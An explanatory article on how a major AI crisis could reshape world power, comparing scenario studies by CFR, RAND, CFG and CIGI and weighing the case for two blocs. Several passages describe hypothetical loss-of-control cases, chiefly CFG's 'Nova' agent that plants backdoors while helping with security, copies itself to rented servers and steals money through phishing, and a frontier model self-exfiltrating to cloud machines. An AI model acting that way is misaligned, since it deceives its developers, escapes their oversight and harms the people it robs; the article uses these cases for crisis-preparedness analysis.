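# How a major AI crisis could reorder international power

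## What an AI crisis is, and what it means to reorder power

Artificial intelligence may one day cause or greatly worsen a disaster large enough to change relations between states. Scholars of international relations, AI researchers and emergency planners have started to ask who would hold power afterwards, and under whose rules. Some expect the world to split into two blocs around the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Others foresee several centres of power, a collapse of common rules, the dominance of a single state, or an agreement to stop building the most advanced systems. These are all projections. Nobody knows of an AI disaster of that size, so the evidence has to come from smaller AI incidents, crises in other fields and expert judgement.

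An AI crisis is an event that AI causes or greatly worsens, that does serious harm across borders, and that forces governments to respond at the highest level. A faulty controller that blacks out one province would not qualify, because the harm stays inside one country. The theft of a customer database would not qualify either if police and regulators can deal with it, even if the customers live in many countries.

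### Four kinds of crisis

In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, describe AI-run energy grids or financial networks whose failures cascade until they paralyse whole countries. Much simpler software helped cause a smaller failure of this kind in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when one very large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost $1 trillion in US market value (Chin, 2025, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*). Prices rebounded in less than half an hour, which is much of the reason no head of government had to respond.

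Deliberate misuse means using AI to cause harm on purpose. A small group might use it to engineer a pathogen or attack a country's infrastructure. Wilkinson and colleagues also include AI-enabled coups, in which plotters combine cyberattacks, mass propaganda and faked videos of national leaders to bring down a government.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop it. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) describe an example in which an unreleased frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at the time) copies itself from its developer's computers onto rented cloud machines. They use the example to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what law would let that agency order a shutdown.

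Another kind of crisis is a military clash that AI makes worse. Autonomous weapons might misidentify a target and set off a war between states that were already at odds. Wilkinson and colleagues class this as malfunction because they follow the three headings of the *International AI Safety Report*: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. For questions of power it deserves a separate category, because the AI may sink only one patrol boat before the two governments escalate to war.

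The cause of an AI crisis matters because it determines whom other states blame. An accident at an American laboratory would damage the standing of the United States, while a Chinese cyberattack with the same death toll would probably rally other countries to the American side. But governments may not know the cause when they have to act. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes, whereas a traditional industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. It also lists attribution, or establishing who or what caused an incident, as a substantial problem. A government could mistake a runaway system for a foreign attack and start a war before learning the real cause.

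The label also leaves out a lot. Mengesha and colleagues wrote crisis scenarios in four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, AI with biology, AI with cyberattack) and rated what a government would need in each scenario. The needs varied about as much within a class as between classes. This was a pilot that rated only 13 of 65 government capabilities, and the researchers themselves treat the numbers as tentative. Still, the result is a reason to look at the particulars of a crisis, such as whether anyone intended it and how bad it gets, rather than rely on its label.

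### Why most incidents are not crises

Small AI incidents are now routine. The AI Incident Database recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a separate monitor. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* puts that monitor's monthly count at 435 at the start of 2026. The OECD's count for one month is higher than the database's for a full year, which suggests that the totals depend heavily on what each compiler accepts as an incident.

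*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), drafted for the OECD, defines four terms in order of severity. An AI hazard could plausibly lead to harm, and this category includes near misses. An AI incident leads to actual harm to health, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. A serious incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources.

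Even the highest level, disaster, is not the same as an AI crisis. A disaster under this definition can be local, such as the flooding of a town after its AI-run dam fails. A crisis can also occur without a disaster. For example, a border clash that kills ten soldiers could lead to urgent overnight talks between presidents without disrupting any society.

Lawmakers have instead used numerical thresholds. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) criticise such thresholds for missing moderate harm, and they built an eight-step test for deciding which incidents need an international response. When they applied it to ten incidents, it classified five as needing international coordination, two as worth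 an alert, and three as needing neither.

Of the ten cases, one on military AI targeting was dropped at the second step because the test relies on existing regulations, which exclude military uses. An incident system of this type would therefore miss a military clash, the kind of crisis that most directly affects the balance of power. Gomez and colleagues did escalate psychological harm from chatbots, which was reasonable because the harm is large and crosses borders. By OpenAI's own figures, about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. But this harm has no start date or single event, and nothing about it forces a head of government to act this week, so it is not a crisis.

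There is no agreed threshold for when an AI incident becomes an emergency. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds that the AI industry's safety frameworks don't clearly define when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that whether an event is treated as an emergency depends partly on whether leaders, experts and media present it as an isolated failure or as a threat that calls for exceptional measures, and that this framing changes what governments can do about it.

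If only events that force a top-level response count as crises, then "crises make governments respond" is true by definition. The open question is how the response changes power and rules. Mengesha and colleagues rate their scenarios as national, global catastrophic or existential. The worst existential scenarios, in which humanity does not survive, are too severe to count here because they would leave no international order to change.

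None of the AI incidents on record, including the serious ones of 2026, has done harm on the scale that these predictions assume.

### The number of powers and the rules they keep

A crisis can reorder power by changing how states divide it, by changing the rules they live under, or both.

Polarity is the number of states with enough power to shape the international system. A unipolar system has one such state, a bipolar system two, and a multipolar system three or more. The usual examples are the Cold War for bipolarity and the years just after the Soviet collapse for unipolarity. In a fragmented order, no common rules hold and no power or bloc can impose them, however many strong states there are.

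The rules that major powers share can change a great deal while the number of powers stays the same, so a "multipolar" order is not always a "fragmented" one. Writers often run the two terms together because more powers means more governments that have to agree. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two poles in 1950 and still were at the end of 1972. No treaty limited their nuclear weapons in 1950, but by the end of 1972 they had signed agreements on nuclear tests, the spread of nuclear weapons and numbers of missiles. Europe had several great powers both after 1815 and in the 1930s. After 1815, five of them met at congresses to settle their disputes, whereas in the 1930s there was hardly a rule that all the powers kept.

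Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* treats the spread of AI capability and the coherence of AI governance as separate questions. Their 2026 survey for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, asked how many actors would be able to build frontier AI, on a scale from two or three (capability concentration) to dozens (diffusion). It asked separately how coherent governance would be, on a scale from common rules with enforcement to a separate, competing framework in each major country. One of the possible worlds listed in the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, is "Fragmented Multipolarity", which suggests that fragmentation and multipolarity are different things.

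In the survey, however, "fragmented" describes only rules on AI, so two blocs with rival AI rulebooks would count as fragmented. That would not make the international order fragmented, because each bloc could still impose rules on its own members. The survey's "actors" also need not be states. If three companies in California were the only builders of frontier AI, capability would be highly concentrated, but that would be little evidence of how many great powers there are.

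Writing on AI safety adds to the confusion, because there "multipolar" often describes a world with many AI developers or advanced AI systems rather than one dominant one. Chin uses "polarity" in a related way, to distinguish harm done by a single AI agent from harm that arises when several agents interact. If one country ran dozens of powerful competing AI systems, and they made it far more powerful than every other country, the world would be multipolar in the AI-safety sense but unipolar in the international relations sense. A warning about "multipolar scenarios" could therefore refer to either meaning.

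### Three worlds that owe nothing to AI

Many forecasts about AI and world order offer the same three outcomes: two blocs, several powers, or disorder. These outcomes come from the general debate about the decline of American leadership. *Three Scenarios for a Post-Trump World*, an essay by the US historian Hal Brands (2026) for Foreign Policy, republished by Al Majalla, gives a recent version. The essay does not discuss AI, and its scenarios depend on the conduct of the United States, above all on American elections.

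Brands describes three possible worlds. In the first, Washington and Beijing lead rival blocs. The Eurasian autocracies side with China, democratic allies around the edge of Eurasia side with the United States, and swing states such as India, Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Indonesia manoeuvre between them. Brands considers this the best outcome that democracies can now hope for. In the second world, several empires carve out regions and set the norms within them. The United States retreats to a sphere that runs from Honolulu to Nuuk, China dominates East and Southeast Asia, Russia dominates the former Soviet lands, and India and Türkiye stake claims nearby. In the third, every state fends for itself. The United States turns predatory and joins China and Russia in wanting to overturn the status quo, while weaker states arm themselves, some perhaps with nuclear weapons.

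The first world differs from the second in its number of powers. The second and third differ much less in this respect, since the United States, China and Russia are great powers in both. They differ mainly in whether anyone enforces rules. Regional empires enforce some in the second world, but nobody does in the third, the self-help world. Brands blurs this distinction when he writes of "multipolar disorder", and the essay's abstract calls the world of empires "a fragmented multipolar system".

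Brands does have an argument for linking polarity to order. In early 2026 the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers (states with real influence that cannot match the strongest) to preserve a tolerable order by working together. Brands calls this an illusion because, he argues, no order survives without the commitment of the strongest states. If he is right, polarity, meaning the number of such states, limits which rules are possible but does not determine them, because those states may or may not commit, however many there are.

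If someone predicts that an AI crisis will produce two blocs, several powers or disorder, the match with Brands's list is no evidence for the prediction, because those outcomes were already under discussion before anyone mentioned AI. The forecaster has to show what the crisis itself would add and why it would make one of them more likely than the others.

### Counting the powers

"Three or more powers" is a blunt category, and a simple formula makes it sharper. Give each state a share of total power, square the shares, add them up, and divide 1 by the result:

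N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Economists use the same sum of squares to measure how concentrated a market is. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Five equal states give an N of exactly 5, and one state with everything gives 1. With invented shares of 45, 40, 5, 5 and 5 percent, the squares add up to 0.2025 + 0.16 + 0.0075 = 0.37, so N is 1/0.37, or about 2.7, which makes this five-state world close to bipolar.

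| Invented shares of power (percent) | Sum of squares | Effective number of powers |
|---|---|---|
| 45, 40, 5, 5, 5 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 30, 25, 15, 15, 15 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| 60, and eight states with 5 each | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 55, 45 | 0.505 | 2.0 |

A crisis that moved the world from the first row to the second would be a real shift towards multipolarity. In the third row, one dominant state and eight small ones produce almost the same N as two near-equal rivals, so N should always be reported with the shares behind it. N also doesn't show which state leads. If the states with 45 and 40 percent changed places, world leadership would pass from one to the other, but N would still be 2.7. If a pandemic reduced every state's power by a fifth, N would not change either, because the shares would stay the same.

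Leaving out alliances is a bigger omission. The fourth row shows the same states as the second, but the state with 30 percent has allied with one of the smaller states and the state with 25 percent has allied with the other two. No state's share has changed, yet a world of 4.5 effective powers now behaves like one of 2.0. The formula also ignores rules, so the Europe of the congresses and the Europe of the 1930s could get the same score.

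The number of great powers also depends on which resource is counted. Compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that train and run AI, might be split among five states as in the first row while their economic output is split as in the second. Both figures would be correct. A crisis could also change which resource matters most. After an engineered pandemic, for example, vaccine factories might matter more than data centres. Anyone who claims that an AI crisis will leave two great powers, or five, needs to say first which resource they are counting.

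## How the scenarios are built and compared

Researchers have no past AI crisis to study, so most of those who ask how one would change world order write scenarios. A scenario is a consistent account of one possible future, meant to test plans rather than to predict. Researchers build scenarios in several ways, and the crisis may be the opening shock, a turning point midway, or the ending. Its position matters because a scenario that ends in disaster doesn't describe the international order that follows.

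### Two axes, four worlds

To build a two-axis matrix, an author picks two important uncertainties, gives each two opposite outcomes, and combines the outcomes into four possible worlds. The author then describes each world in enough detail for a government to test a plan against it.

CFR's 2026 project crosses capability concentration with governance coherence. In CFR's questionnaire, each is a slider from 0 to 100. Low numbers stand for concentrated capability and coherent rules, high numbers for diffusion and competing rules. (The published results run the other way, so a low governance score there means low coherence.)

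The experts disagree about capability, probably because of a technical dispute. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, describe two groups. One expects scaling laws to hold, meaning that more data, computing power and model size will keep reliably producing better AI, which would keep frontier AI too expensive for most countries. The other expects new algorithms or chips to make it cheap.

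| CFR's world | Who can build frontier AI | Rules on AI | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated Bipolarity | Two or three actors | Common and enforced | Bipolar, with shared rules |
| Contested Hegemony | Two or three actors | Competing | Bipolar, or one leader under challenge |
| Fragmented Multipolarity | Dozens of actors | Competing | Multipolar or fragmented |
| Inclusive Governance | Dozens of actors | Common and enforced | Multipolar, with shared rules |

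The last column is only approximate. The familiar prediction of two rival blocs belongs under Contested Hegemony, even though another world has "bipolarity" in its name. Regulated Bipolarity is closer to US-Soviet relations at the end of 1972, when the two countries had signed arms agreements, than to their relations in 1950. Fragmented Multipolarity covers both a world where several great powers each keep order in their own region and one where nobody keeps order anywhere.

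Some predicted outcomes have no cell of their own. A single dominant state and two equal rivals would both count as "concentrated". An agreed halt to frontier AI would fall in the coherent half because it would need common rules, but the capability slider measures who could build frontier systems, not whether anyone is building them. A separate question in the questionnaire comes closer to measuring polarity. Respondents choose the most likely AI landscape by 2035 from two versions of a US-China duopoly, a world of five or more leaders, American dominance and Chinese dominance.

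CFR treats the crisis as a turning point that pushes the world towards a different cell of the matrix, not as a cell itself. A serious AI accident or security incident with international repercussions is one of seven events it lists, along with others such as the nationalisation of a leading AI lab and a binding treaty. Respondents rate how far each event would move their estimates on both axes if it happened within three years.

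### One attack, four responses

Suppose, as an invented example, that in 2029 the world scores 60 on capability and 70 on governance in the questionnaire's coding. Frontier AI is spreading and the major countries have rival rules, so the scenario is Fragmented Multipolarity. Criminals then use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, to write malware. The malware shuts down hospital and payment systems in thirty countries for nine days. Hundreds of patients die, and heads of government hold emergency talks.

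Washington and Beijing respond by banning the release of powerful open-weight models and requiring bulk buyers of AI chips to apply for a licence. Many smaller developers drop out, which moves capability 25 points towards concentration, to 35. The two governments write matching bans and press other countries to copy them, but neither lets the other inspect its data centres. This counts as a 15-point move towards coherence, which takes governance from 70 to 55. The resulting world, with capability at 35 and governance at 55, is Contested Hegemony.

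Other responses to the same attack lead elsewhere:

| Response | Capability | Governance | Resulting world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching bans, no inspections | 35 | 55 | Contested Hegemony |
| Matching bans with inspections | 35 | 40 | Regulated Bipolarity |
| Washington blames Beijing, and each side acts alone | 35 | 90 | Contested Hegemony |
| No bans, and more countries build their own models | 75 | 80 | Fragmented Multipolarity |

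The malware is identical in all four rows, which differ in whom governments blame and what they are willing to sign. The labels don't show how similar two outcomes are. The first and third rows both end in Contested Hegemony, although the two presidents have just reached an agreement in the first and may be close to war in the third. The first and second rows have different labels because of a few inspectors.

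All the numbers were made up for the example, so the matrix can organise a guess about a crisis but can't test it. It also treats the two pushes as separate when they may well be linked. Inspectors can watch three licensed developers more easily than forty, so a crisis that concentrated capability might also make common rules easier to achieve. But it might make them harder to achieve if the thirty countries that lost their AI industries refused to recognise the rules.

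### Three questions, eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's former national security adviser, and Tal Feldman start from three yes-or-no questions: whether AI progress will continue to superintelligence (hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work), whether rivals can easily copy a breakthrough, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. The combinations of answers give eight possible worlds.

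The method handles more than two uncertainties with little added complexity, and it makes the effect of a shock easy to trace. None of the three questions is about a crisis, so a crisis can affect the scenario only by changing an answer. If thieves stole a leading lab's model and put it online, copying would go from hard to easy, and the other two answers could stay the same. An AI accident in the United States might persuade Beijing to race, or to stop racing. Each world differs from exactly three others by a single answer, and an analyst can ask which of those three a given crisis makes more likely.

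The drawback is that the answers leave out intermediate cases. A rival that can copy a breakthrough after eighteen months, at half the original cost, is neither shut out nor on equal terms. The length of that delay could matter more to the balance of power than any other number in the exercise.

### RAND's grid of outcomes

The US research organisation RAND relied more on experts. For *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) read the literature, drafted scenarios, tried them out in 26 interviews with AI researchers, geopolitical thinkers and former policymakers, and then revised them. The scenarios concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. They looked for the futures with the largest impact rather than the most probable ones.

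Two dimensions order the result. One is whether a single actor or several develop AGI. The other is who comes out ahead.

| Geopolitical outcome | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New ’90s |
| A US rival gains | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| The United States and its rivals both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
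| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

RAND's grid looks like CFR's matrix, but one of its axes is the outcome itself. RAND starts from an outcome, such as "a US rival gains," and works back to a story that would produce it. CFR's axes are conditions, and the reader has to work out who gains from them. RAND's method is a sensible way to look for dangers, but it gives no evidence about which danger is more likely, because the grid has the same number of stories for every outcome.

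Pavel and colleagues say they designed the scenarios to show that centralisation is a crucial determinant of the outcome. The grid can't show this, because all four outcomes appear in both columns. Any support for the claim must come from the reasoning within the stories and from the interviews. The researchers acknowledge that most of their interviewees were AI experts, which may have tilted the scenarios towards technical matters.

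The crisis plays different roles in RAND's scenarios. In "The Corked Bottle", the turning point is a large-scale malfunction that leads the world to halt AGI development, according to a summary by geopolitic.ro (2025). The earlier *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) presents a simpler set of four scenarios that differ in who controls AI. In one of them, worry about catastrophe is enough to make the US government seize control of AI development even without a disaster, and other governments may then start their own programmes.

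RAND also runs exercises that begin with a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series in which a simulated national security adviser leads participants through an acute crisis for the United States. The crisis is also a sign that the world is heading toward a transformative AI future. This format is better suited to studying what officials would do in the first days than where power would end up ten years later.

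### A breach and two endings

Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, combined a much larger grid with storytelling. They listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and cut them to nine that were as independent of one another as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question with a definition. For "Powerful open-weight models", for example, the answer is yes if anyone can download a model trained with more than 10²⁷ computing operations. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

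The team then checked pairs and triplets of answers and threw out combinations that looked inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out an escalating US-China AI race without AI that greatly speeds up AI research, reasoning that governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. CFG describes four such rules, which would reduce the 512 combinations to 210 if applied strictly. Narrowing these to about ten stories took much more judgement, because the team grouped combinations it considered similar.

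These rules can remove an outcome without anyone noticing. CFG discarded worlds in which one developer is at least a year ahead of everybody, the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and no multilateral agreement exists. A Chinese developer two years ahead of everyone would satisfy all three conditions, even though they look contradictory at first, because the Americans would then be behind. Read literally, the rule deletes every world in which China has a clear lead and no multilateral agreement exists, which CFG may not have intended. Another rule removed worlds where powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale. CFG says it did so because misuse matters more for policy, not because the benign version is unlikely.

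The researchers then wrote each scenario year by year and took it to 20 experts over several months. In some drafts, they assumed that an AI arms race would lead to open conflict. Some experts objected that rivals might settle into a long stand-off instead, so the researchers gave the arms-race scenario an ending for each possibility. The final set has five scenarios with two endings each.

In "Diplomacy", one of the scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, the turning point is a breach in late 2027. An AI agent called Nova hides backdoors in its developer's systems while helping engineers improve their security. Months later, a user presses it to make fast money from cryptocurrency. Nova finds a backdoor, copies itself to rented servers in several countries, and collects about $140,000, mostly by phishing and emptying digital wallets, before the company and US Cyber Command shut it down.

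Nobody dies and the sum involved is trivial, so the breach falls well short of an AI crisis, but governments respond as though it were one. The US president asks companies to pause deployment, governments hold an emergency summit in Washington, and the American and Chinese leaders set up a hotline. In 2029 the two countries agree to restrict public releases of more capable models and to ban large open-source ones, though both continue development privately.

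The story then splits into two endings. In "Licensed Utopia", the United States, the EU, China and dozens of other countries sign a treaty under which companies need a licence to build advanced AI, and the International Atomic Energy Agency enforces it. In "Unstable Pause", competition restarts the race. Both endings follow from the same breach and first agreement, so CFG's writers evidently don't think the incident settles the outcome.

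The writers added Nova's breach to move the story from one set of answers to another. None of the grid's nine questions covers whether an AI system escapes control. The closest is whether anyone knows a reliable method to make even very capable AI systems share their developer's goals. A "no" makes a breach like Nova's possible but doesn't mean that one happens. The writers also had to decide how strongly governments would react to a theft of $140,000, and much of what the scenario implies about crises depends on that decision.

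### A workshop and five world orders

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and Canada's Privy Council Office brought about 30 people to Ottawa for a day, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The background paper, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota adapted for publication as *AI National Security Scenarios*, used three variables: how fast AI improves (five options), whether people can reliably control it (two), and how many actors are at the frontier (three). That gives 30 combinations.

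The workshop considered five scenarios. In "AI Stall", AI barely progresses by 2030. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is powerful but still short of AGI. "Hypercompetition" has two or more controllable superintelligences, "Hyperpower" has only one, and "Rogue ASI" has at least one that nobody controls. Cass-Beggs and da Mota preferred extreme cases because governments neglect them. They called human control of superintelligence highly unlikely, but included it because some companies and policymakers are aiming for it.

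For most of these scenarios, the report describes a world and then lists the crises that could result, such as regional or global accidents in "Precarious Precipice" and a catastrophic war in "Hypercompetition". This helps a security service decide what to prepare for, but the report largely leaves out how a crisis would change the world order. It briefly mentions one exception, where the crisis is a possible cause of the scenario: a major global cyber event could make AI progress stall.

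An earlier CIGI set, *Scenarios of Evolving Global Order* (Samson, Kalash and colleagues, 2024), is about world order itself. It arranges five scenarios from the most modest change to the most radical: reform of the present system, its replacement, a world of blocs, disorder, and transformation by a global shock. Each scenario has two or more possible routes. For the global shock, it develops accelerated climate change and a breakthrough in AI and computing, and mentions pandemics and financial crises as other possible triggers. In the technology version, three separate digital systems form around the United States, China and Europe.

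The transformation scenario begins with a shock. Samson and colleagues also list a crisis among the assumptions behind the reform scenario, because governments may not repair existing institutions until something frightens them. A crisis could therefore trigger either the smallest change in the set or the largest. Anyone using these scenarios to predict the effect of an AI crisis would still have to explain why governments would repair the system in one case and lose it in the other.

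### How to tell a good set from a bad one

Consistency is the easiest thing to check, since it only requires asking whether all parts of a scenario can be true together. CFG checked this systematically, though not perfectly. CFR's Inclusive Governance scenario would benefit from the same check. It requires dozens of independent builders to obey enforced rules, so anyone presenting it should explain who enforces them.

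The range of outcomes that the scenarios cover matters just as much. All five of CIGI's world orders assume that the world is already multipolar and will stay so. Samson and colleagues admit that it might turn out otherwise, but their scenarios can't be used to explore whether a crisis would produce two great powers or five. RAND's grid includes two kinds of halt, which CFR's matrix lacks. CFR's matrix also leaves out whether people can control AI, which might be the first thing governments wanted to know if a runaway system caused the crisis.

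A set of scenarios should also state its assumptions. RAND drew on its own technique of assumption-based planning, in which analysts write down a plan's assumptions and look for signposts, or early signs that one of them is failing. All eight of its futures assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. If that is wrong, or happens much later than expected, all eight lose much of their value. CFG hedges against this by including a scenario in which progress levels off.

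Signposts are useful only if observers can check them, and CFG's definitions make that possible. For example, a "multilateral AI safety agreement" must bind at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, and must restrict the most powerful models. A signpost such as "the rules-based order weakens" is much harder to check because analysts could disagree about whether it has happened.

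The most practical test of a plan is whether it works in several scenarios. For a middle power facing the invented malware attack, backup systems that let hospitals and shops work offline would help under all four responses. A seat on an international inspection body would be useful only if Washington and Beijing accept inspections. A summary of Sullivan and Feldman's article by the Mexican university UDLAP similarly recommends choosing one scenario as the base case, then testing policies against more dangerous ones.

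Several of the teams use the number of leading AI developers as a main variable, but the teams are not independent, so their agreement supports the scenarios less than agreement among separate teams would. Some of it is agreement among people who read and comment on each other's drafts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota were both among the 20 experts whom CFG consulted, as was Jeff Alstott of RAND, whom Pavel and colleagues thank in their report.

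### Objections and a partial defence

Critics of scenarios worry most about vivid detail, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as told. If the Nova story needs ten things to happen, and each has an 80 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. Yet readers tend to feel that detail makes a story more likely. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the following year. Other forecasters judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same break. An invasion followed by a break can't be more probable than a break alone, with or without an invasion, but the forecasters rated it more than three times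 as likely.

Added detail can make an AI crisis scenario more convincing without making it more likely. "A rogue AI attacks the power grid and the world splits into two blocs" sounds more convincing than "the world splits into two blocs", but it can't be more likely because it requires both events to happen. One remedy is to ask people how likely the outcome is before they read the story.

Scenario writers also choose the axes, which determine the possible answers. If CFR had crossed capability concentration with human control of AI, it would have produced four different worlds, and experts would have spent their time on different dangers. Asking more people helps only somewhat. CFG drew on the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in repeated rounds and revise their views after seeing each other's answers. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Francesco Bertolotti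 and Luca Mari, 2025) replaced the expert panel with language models. The models don't get tired, but they have biases and out-of-date knowledge, and their answers are sensitive to how the exercise starts. They have also learned from what people write about the future of AI, so their agreement with published scenarios would be weak evidence for those scenarios.

The scenarios also lack probabilities. CFG considered giving likelihoods and decided not to. Samson and colleagues do not rank their five world orders, and RAND's team chose its futures for their impact. Together, these works describe many ways a crisis could reorder power but give readers almost no idea which are most likely.

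Practitioners reply that they are not making forecasts. Cass-Beggs and da Mota ask readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider what would follow if a scenario occurred. The Atlantic Council's *Three worlds in 2035* says its main purpose is to learn how today's decisions could make the future better or worse, though it grants that the real 2035 might vaguely resemble one of its worlds. CFG wants to clarify how assumptions about progress and power lead to different policy problems.

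This is a fair answer to the complaint that a scenario did not come true, but a weaker one for a finance ministry, which can't pay to prepare for everything. Cass-Beggs and da Mota themselves return to probability when they argue for action. They write that governments would be irresponsible to ignore AGI or superintelligence even if the chance of it within five years were only 5 percent, an argument that would not hold if the chance were one in a million.

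Officials often don't need exact odds to make a decision, however. Suppose the offline backup for hospitals and shops costs $2 billion and would prevent $100 billion in losses if the attack came. The backup is worth its cost if the chance of an attack during its lifetime is above 2 percent. Officials who disagree about whether that chance is 5 or 30 percent can therefore approve the same budget. An official who puts it at 1 percent should vote against the budget, even if the scenario is compelling.

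## The case for two blocs

The two-bloc prediction requires less change than the others. The United States and China already lead in AI, so a crisis would only have to keep other countries from catching up and push them to pick a side.

### Two leaders already

Segal's CFR essay *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as bipolar today. The United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. As of May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance (roughly, the combined power of the chips that train and run AI) and China had 15 percent. Segal doesn't claim that this must last, but he thinks the middle powers may never catch up if frontier models keep needing enormous amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI starts to speed up its own development.

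The distribution of compute is lopsided for a bipolar world. The United States has 75 percent and China 15 percent, which gives an effective number of powers of about 1.7, however the remaining 10 percent is divided. Counts and tests of AI models put China closer. Zee News' *AI की अगली महाशक्ति कौन* cites Stanford figures of 59 notable American models and 35 Chinese ones in 2025. It also cites a gap of only 2.7 percent in measured performance between the two countries' best models by March 2026, which makes China look like a peer.

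In an essay published in Foreign Affairs in October 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that the United States and China are building empires. Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026) summarises their comparison with Britain, which ruled less through territory than through coaling stations, the Suez Canal and undersea telegraph cables. The AI equivalents are chips, minerals and models, which the imperial centre can supply to everyone else or withhold. A Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), includes another claim relevant to polarity, that a country below some minimum of energy, capital and compute can't compete at all.

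Some people who promote the two-power story profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for military contracts and against regulation. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. This profit motive doesn't make the chip figures wrong, but they show only that two countries lead, and a bloc also requires other countries to follow the leader.

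### From a disaster to two camps

Suppose an AI system escapes from an American laboratory and shuts down ports in a dozen countries. The argument that such a crisis would lead to two blocs has four steps.

Governments first bring the leading AI companies under state control. The president's immediate difficulty is that the people who understand the system work for a private firm. Officials will want to know which other models exist, guard them against theft and decide who may use them. They could do this without buying the company, by classifying its research, stationing inspectors in its offices or forbidding it to release anything without permission.

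In "The New '90s", one of the RAND scenarios by Pavel and colleagues, Washington takes direct control of AI because the technology proves much better at finding security holes than at fixing them. Washington could draw the same lesson from the port disaster. However, the scenario ends with American dominance because China falls more than a year behind. State control therefore leads to two blocs only if China keeps up.

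The US government has already shown that it will put heavy pressure on an AI company even without a disaster. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to use Anthropic's model Claude for any lawful military purpose, and Anthropic refused to remove its safeguards. As Fried recounts for the Hudson Institute, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using the company's technology. The Pentagon's chief, Pete Hegseth, declared the firm a "supply chain risk", a label that the government had never applied to an American company. This is good evidence that the government is willing to coerce AI companies, but it does little to show that a takeover is coming, because the government punished Anthropic by refusing to be its customer. *AI wars*, an opinion piece in the Hindustan Times, nevertheless predicts that work on the most capable systems will be regulated, and perhaps wholly subordinated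 to national security.

China is already closer to state control of AI. Segal has little doubt that the Communist Party controls the country's technology firms, even where their interests differ from the Party's. Chinese models must also pass security and ideological reviews before release, according to Infobae.

The second step is to restrict access. A government that has just taken charge of a dangerous model is unlikely to let foreigners use it freely, and it will want to control the chips that could train another. Washington already expects partners that receive its models and chips to follow American export limits and rely less on Chinese technology, according to *Войната за AI могъщество*, a Bulgarian summary of the Foreign Affairs essay. After a disaster, those conditions would probably get stricter and more countries would accept them.

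They would accept them because of the third step, the search for a protector. A country whose ports are down needs someone who can find the flaw, repair it and stop the next attack. In *The New Bipolar World of AI*, Tugendhat defines AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate, secure and deploy advanced foundational systems, and says that access to powerful tools is not enough. By that standard, almost every country would need help, and only two could provide much of it.

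Something similar happened on a small scale in 2026, when Anthropic held back Mythos, a model exceptionally good at exposing security flaws, and let what the Hindustan Times piece calls "responsible parties" patch their systems. Everyone else had to wait. But in this case a company decided who got help, and it did not ask anyone for an alliance.

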